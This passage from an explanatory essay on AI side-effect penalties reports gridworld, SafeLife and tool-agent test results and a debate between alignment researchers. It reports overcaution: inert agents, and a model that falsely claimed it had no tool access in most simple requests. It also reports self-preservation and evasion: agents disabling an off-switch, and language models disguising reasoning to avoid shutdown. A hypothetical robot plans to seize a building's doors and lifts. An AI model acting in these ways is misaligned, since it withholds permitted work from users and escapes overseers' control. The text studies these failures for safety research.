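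Hudson reports that this worked in small grids. He also tested language models by describing such a goal in their instructions, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. This test shows how the models behave when told to adopt the goal, which is weaker evidence than training them to have it. Still, the proof covers almost any goal, so in principle a designer could apply it to a robot that revises its beliefs about side effects. The robot might let its owner stop it even when it is almost certain that the vase is rubbish, but this wouldn't protect the vase if she noticed too late.

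The final argument for a fixed rule is that it can fail independently of the rest of the system. Suppose a learned model of human preferences is badly wrong in 10% of situations, and a fixed penalty fails to prevent serious harm in 20%. If the failures are independent, they coincide in only 2% of situations. If the penalty comes from the same learned model as the reward, both may fail in the full 10%. Turner's objection to learned penalties applies most strongly to a penalty that shrinks as the system gains confidence, because that penalty would be weakest when the system was confidently wrong.

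### Combining the two

A designer can use evidence to estimate the cost of ordinary side effects and subtract a small fixed penalty as well:

Score = E[R_true | evidence] − μ × d

μ is a second penalty weight that only people can change. After the owner calls the vase rubbish, the shortcut scores 9.5 − 6μ and the detour scores 8 − 2μ. The owner's remark is therefore enough to make the shortcut win as long as μ is below 0.375. At μ = 0.2, for example, the shortcut wins by 8.3 to 7.6.

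Suppose the robot finds a plan to take control of every door and lift in the building. The plan earns 12 for fast deliveries and has a deviation of 100. The robot's evidence, which may be mistaken or incomplete, suggests that nobody would mind. At μ = 0.2, the plan scores 12 − 0.2 × 100 = −8, so the robot rejects it. More evidence of the same kind can't change this, because the expected harm is already zero.

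This division suits the two purposes of impact penalties because a system can learn from ordinary damage but may not get a chance to learn from a catastrophe.

The combination also has drawbacks. It counts a valued vase twice, once in the expected reward and again in the fixed penalty. The fixed penalty would block a large change that people urgently want, such as unlocking every door during a fire, unless they had authorised it beforehand. The combination also depends on a deviation measure that gives control of the building a much higher score than a broken vase, and a measure that counts only losses might not do this.

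## Testing for damage and for inaction

A robot that never moves breaks nothing, so a low damage score may show only that the robot did nothing. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tests two versions of the penalty on 100 parcels and gets these (invented) results.

| | Parcels delivered | Vases broken | Vases broken per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Always waits | 0 | 0 | None delivered |
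| Version A | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Version B | 90 | 9 | 0.1 |

Version A broke far fewer vases than version B, but it delivered almost nothing and did twice as much damage per parcel.

The designer could also get a low damage score without any impact measure, by running the unpenalised robot on one parcel in ten and switching it off for the rest. It would deliver 10 parcels and break 10 vases. This mixture cuts the damage and the work by the same proportion, and a penalty is worth having only if it does better. Version B does much better, because a mixture that delivered 90 parcels would break 90 vases.

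### A test procedure

1. **Score the task and the side effects separately, and report both.** The damage score should reflect what the designer wants, and the system should not see it. It should also differ from the deviation measure used in the penalty, because a system can do well on the measure it was trained on even if that measure is a bad one.
2. **Run two reference systems on the same tasks.** A version with no penalty shows whether there was any damage to prevent. A version that always takes the default action shows how high a system can score by doing nothing.
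3. **Sweep the penalty weight λ from zero up to the point where the system is inert.** Report the results at every weight, since the width of the usable range shows how much room for error a designer would have. Choose the final weight on one set of tasks and test it on another.
4. **Include tasks that require a large or irreversible change.** The omelette is an example, because a penalty might protect every vase and still stop the robot from breaking an egg. Other tasks should require the system to stop or ask a question, so that a system that always acts can't get full marks either.

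The published tests follow parts of this procedure, and the parts they leave out limit what their results show.

### Small gridworlds

A gridworld is a simulated grid of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of gridworlds for testing agents for safety problems, including side effects. Each has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that represents what the designer wants.

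In the side-effect grid, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step. The performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Suppose the short route takes five steps and the safe route seven.

| Behaviour | Reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, box in the corner | 45 | 35 |
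| Safe route | 43 | 43 |
| Never reaches the goal in 100 steps | −100 | −100 |

The reward function scores the short route highest, while the performance function puts the safe route first. An agent that never reaches the goal scores lowest on both, although it does no damage. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counter-intuitive, but they wanted the performance function to represent the true reward, which includes completing the task. However, a single number can't show whether an agent lost points for damage or for doing too little.

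Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms without an impact penalty, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden function, as the researchers expected. They describe the grids as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that fails in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety.

Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in a similar set of grids. They combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and the measure from attainable utility preservation (AUP). They also varied the discounting and whether the penalty counted gains. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. In the table, a score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the unsafe behaviour.

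| Grid | Score with no penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | Only unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | All pass | Most versions put the vase back | All pass |
| Box in the way | 0 | Unreachability fails, the others pass | Unreachability fails, the others pass | Unreachability fails, the others pass |

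Without a penalty, the agent already behaved well most of the time in the sushi and vase grids, so these grids mainly test whether a penalty causes bad behaviour. Only the box grid tests whether a penalty prevents damage that would otherwise happen. It also requires a mild irreversible change, because the agent cannot restore the starting state by either route.

The comparison also explains why unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state as the baseline. The agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect its choices. Like the unpenalised agent, it left the sushi alone because it gained nothing by taking it.

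With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent consistently left the vase off the belt only when moving it carried no penalty, as with the undiscounted measures that counted only losses. An agent using one discounted version of the AUP measure also left the vase off some of the time, but Krakovna and colleagues think it had probably not finished learning.

Relative reachability and the AUP measure did best overall with stepwise inaction as the baseline. An undiscounted version of relative reachability that counted only losses did equally well with inaction from the start as the baseline. In another grid, which had an off-switch, every agent penalised relative to the starting state left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. A designer who tested only that grid might have chosen the starting-state baseline, even though it led the agent to take away the customer's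 sushi. Krakovna and colleagues did not test stepwise inaction in the off-switch grid, because their way of computing rollouts didn't work in a grid with chance events.

For each penalty and grid, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The results therefore show that a good weight existed in each grid, but not how wide the usable range was or whether a designer who couldn't see the hidden score would have found it. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

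The first AUP experiments also used grids of this kind and included ablations, in which researchers change one part of a method to see what it contributes. As described earlier, the agent disabled its off-switch when the penalty counted only losses. Turner and colleagues later reported that the agent needed about five auxiliary rewards to do well in one grid. Adding more of these rewards reduced side effects without making the agent worse at its task, but this pattern did not hold in a larger world.

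### SafeLife

In a discussion of whether impact measures could ever be useful, Krakovna suggested that the most informative next step was to try them beyond gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, offered a harder test, which they presented as a way to measure progress on side effects. They wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

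SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its neighbours determine its state at the next step. Simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. An agent walks around this grid, creating and destroying cells. No cell can appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it.

The agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, and the damage score measures how far their final arrangement differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the damage score. An agent that stands still gets a perfect damage score of 0.

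Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Their single auxiliary reward came from the small trained network described earlier. They compared AUP with an unpenalised agent trained by the same algorithm, and with an agent penalised for the distance between the current grid and the starting grid.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects compared with no penalty | Distance penalty |
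|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

On the last task, AUP earned more reward than the unpenalised agent and disturbed less than half as many green cells, so it did better than any mixture of that agent and an inert one. The distance penalty failed on this task because the world kept changing, and the agent trained with it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

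AUP did much worse when the task was to remove red cells, preventing only a quarter of the damage. The distance penalty prevented more damage in the two middle tasks. But only the agent changed anything in those worlds, so distance from the starting grid was close to what the damage score measured.

Turner and colleagues' tests of different penalty weights show why the damage score is not enough. During training, they gradually raised the weight, λ, from 0.001 to a final value, normally 0.1. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Standing still earns the best damage score, so a designer who looked only at that score would have chosen an agent that did nothing.

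Raising the penalty's weight slowly gives the agent time to learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. However, the agent causes damage early on, which is acceptable in a game but might not be in a factory.

One auxiliary reward was enough for good results, but four or eight gave worse results, the opposite of the pattern in the small grids. Turner and colleagues suggest that one works because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including whichever goal the auxiliary reward represents. They had no explanation for why more rewards did worse.

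They also replaced the trained network with a random formula that turned a shrunken image of the grid into a number. This version cut side effects by 48% on the task with random yellow cells but had little effect on the other tasks. So the choice of auxiliary reward mattered, even though nobody had chosen one for its connection with green cells.

The AUP agent sometimes earned more reward than the agent with no penalty, even though a penalty should make the task harder. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn good behaviour sooner. An agent that had already found the best possible policy could not benefit in this way, so the penalty may reduce reward once learning algorithms improve.

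The results varied between sets of randomly generated levels. On the first task, with the normal settings, AUP left 28% of the unpenalised agent's side effects in the main comparison, but just over half in the sweep, where it earned 98% of that agent's reward. Even the weaker result is an improvement, because replacing the unpenalised agent with an inert one about half the time would prevent as much damage but lose about half the reward.

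In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues scored each agent on the eight levels it had trained on, so the scores don't show how it would behave on a new level. The sweep included a harder version with a new level in every episode. Side effects generally rose with the number of levels, but agents with even the worst AUP settings did less damage than agents with no penalty. When the network compressed the view into 16 numbers instead of one, AUP reduced side effects in the harder version without losing reward.

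Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the SafeLife study. Turner points out that each SafeLife level offers many chances to cause side effects, while each of the earlier grids offered only one. Overman and Bayati have since applied a penalty of the same form to a language model playing text adventures, with the results given earlier. The SafeLife study is evidence that a general penalty can prevent much of the damage in a large, chaotic world without stopping the agent from doing its task, but its agents were small networks trained for one game.

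### Agents that use tools

AI agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as a function that deletes a calendar event or sends an email. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated world that scores both unrequested changes and unnecessary caution. They did not use an impact penalty. The λ in their formula weights a training term that makes the model less likely to repeat particular mistakes.

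In this world, called EffectWorld, every tool has a label describing its effect. Some tools only compute or read information, some make changes the agent can correct later, and some make changes nobody can undo. Sending an email belongs in the last group because the recipients will have read it.

A scoring program replays each agent's actions and checks the final state. The agent fails if it changes anything outside the goal, takes an irreversible action without the user's confirmation, repeats an action such as a payment, or changes something it hasn't first looked at. It also fails if it doesn't finish the task. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel an event and adds that there is no need to ask first, so an agent that asks anyway fails.

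Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models, mainly one with 4 billion parameters, on correct examples of office tasks involving a calendar, contacts and email. They tested the models on similar tasks, on harder office tasks, and in an online shop with tools that were not in the training examples. The table shows the main model's results before training and after each of four kinds of training. The last column shows how many payments, cancellations and refunds the model made without confirmation in 547 shop tasks.

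| Training | Office | Harder office tasks | Shop | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| The same, with examples of declining when a tool is missing | 99.6% | 83.7% | 77.9% | 42 |
| The same, with examples of declining when the tools don't fit | 99.0% | 83.0% | 73.9% | 64 |
| Correct examples, then training to prefer good actions to bad ones | 99.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

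Training made the model much better at its tasks but worse at asking before spending someone's money in an unfamiliar shop. The version in the last row made the fewest unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds, but it also completed the fewest shop tasks. Ranking the versions only by unconfirmed actions would have put it first.

The examples of declining were meant to teach the model when not to act. They made the model better at the harder office tasks when a tool was missing, mainly because it stopped replying to senders who had never written. In the shop, it made fewer calls per task, but more of its irreversible actions lacked confirmation. A simple count of actions would therefore have been a poor measure of safety.

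A smaller model, Falcon3-3B, became almost inert after the same training, much like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving. Its calls in the shop fell from 6.2 per task to 0.01, and its rule violations fell to zero. Its success rate fell by about half, from 35.4% to 17.4%. It may not have fallen further because in four of the 13 kinds of shop task, the right outcome is that nothing irreversible happens.

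Every version of the main model, including the model before training, scored 0% on two kinds of task with ambiguous requests. In these tasks, the user gave a first name shared by two contacts, and the agent had to ask which one the user meant before it changed anything. One trained version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. Correct guesses also counted as failures, because the agent had acted without knowing what the user wanted. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that models probably need examples of asking this kind of question, since punishing wrong guesses did not teach them to ask.

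They also ran their models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. In some of its questions, none of the available tools fits the request, so the right response is to call nothing. An early version of the main model answered 95.8% of these correctly, up from 88.8% before training. But it also called no tool in 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. In 255 of these cases, its response was that it had no access to the tool, and in most of the others it worked out the answer in prose. It had learned this behaviour from stock refusals in public training data. It scored 99.4% on the office tasks, so only the outside test revealed the problem.

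Another small model, Phi-4-mini, got 100% on the questions with no suitable tool because the scoring program couldn't find a readable call in any of its answers. It got 0% on the questions that needed a call. A system broken in this way passes any test that only checks whether it avoids acting.

EffectWorld also has limits. Its simulated user approves every proposal it recognises, even if the agent proposes cancelling the wrong event, so it can confirm actions that a person would not have wanted. The models tested are far smaller than the leading systems, which may be better at asking questions.

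Other tests each cover one side of the problem. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, ClawsBench (2026) found unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs by agents that handled simulated mail, calendars and documents, even with full supporting software. When2Call (2025) tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. EffectWorld combines both sides in one score. Its labels could also provide a simple deviation measure that penalises irreversible actions more than changes the agent can correct. Kovalenko and Redchych didn't test such a penalty, so their results show that language-model agents can fail in both directions, but not whether an impact measure would help.

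### Would a working penalty matter?

Even a penalty that passed all these tests might not prevent the worst outcomes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, hopes that AI systems will help people negotiate agreements, improve their institutions and build safer AI. He thinks the most likely bad future is one in which AI keeps accelerating change in the world until people can no longer understand or steer what is happening. He asked in what sense that future involves more objective impact than the good one.

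Suppose one AI adviser helps two countries reach a sound treaty and another leads them into a bad one. If both treaties change the world equally, an impact penalty lowers both plans' scores by the same amount, whatever its weight. The plan with the higher specified reward therefore stays ahead, even if it leads to the bad treaty, until the penalty is strong enough to stop both.

Christiano accepted that low impact would be useful if people could build AI that transforms the world, had all agreed not to, and worried about doing so by accident. He thought this situation was coherent but unlikely.

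Turner replied that an impact measure could limit how far any single system pushes the world in one direction, and so help to slow things down. He also hoped it would let people build systems that only answer technical questions, and then use those systems to solve harder alignment problems. He admitted that, at first glance, using their answers would not be low impact.

He wanted a measure under which many low-impact systems acting together would have no more impact than the sum of their separate limits. This would be useful, but it answers only part of Christiano's objection, because a million small limits can still add up to a large change. The grid, SafeLife and EffectWorld tests can't show how the impacts of many systems combine, since each runs one agent at a time.

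Developers may also set the penalty weight too low. On AXRP in 2021, Turner imagined a knob that controls how much impact a powerful system may have. Competition would push firms to turn it up a little to get more work out of their systems. If many firms decide independently, the least cautious one determines the risk, and Turner expected somebody to turn the knob too far. Turner and colleagues had also warned, in publishing their SafeLife results, that developers may cut corners on safety if AUP makes their system worse at its task. The pressure should be weaker where the penalty barely reduces performance, as on three of the four SafeLife tasks.

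Turner had earlier stated how confident he was in several claims, at the end of a long series of essays on impact.

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| Some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks, for systems less capable than people | 65% |
| Badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give a system reasons to seek power | 70% |
| If that is true, an idealised form of AUP prevents catastrophe | 85% |
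| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

The second and third figures together imply a probability of at least 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%, that the idealised form would work. His much lower figure for a simple formula shows he thought this idea might be far from something a designer could write down.

He also argued that designers could lower the penalty until the system chose a reasonable plan, provided that every catastrophic plan required much more power than a reasonable one, such as ten times as much. By the formula for the usable range, if the catastrophic plan causes ten times the deviation, a safe weight exists as long as that plan earns less than ten times the reward. Christiano objects that many bad futures may not involve such a difference.

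Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's work because he approved of the way Turner did research, but he wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment.

By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner was less hopeful about using impact measures to make very powerful systems safe. He cited competition between firms and pointed out that the approach doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a system adopts the goal its designers train it on. If a system learned some other goal, the penalty might not affect its behaviour at all. He still described a more practical aim of getting a robot to do its job among breakable things without breaking them.
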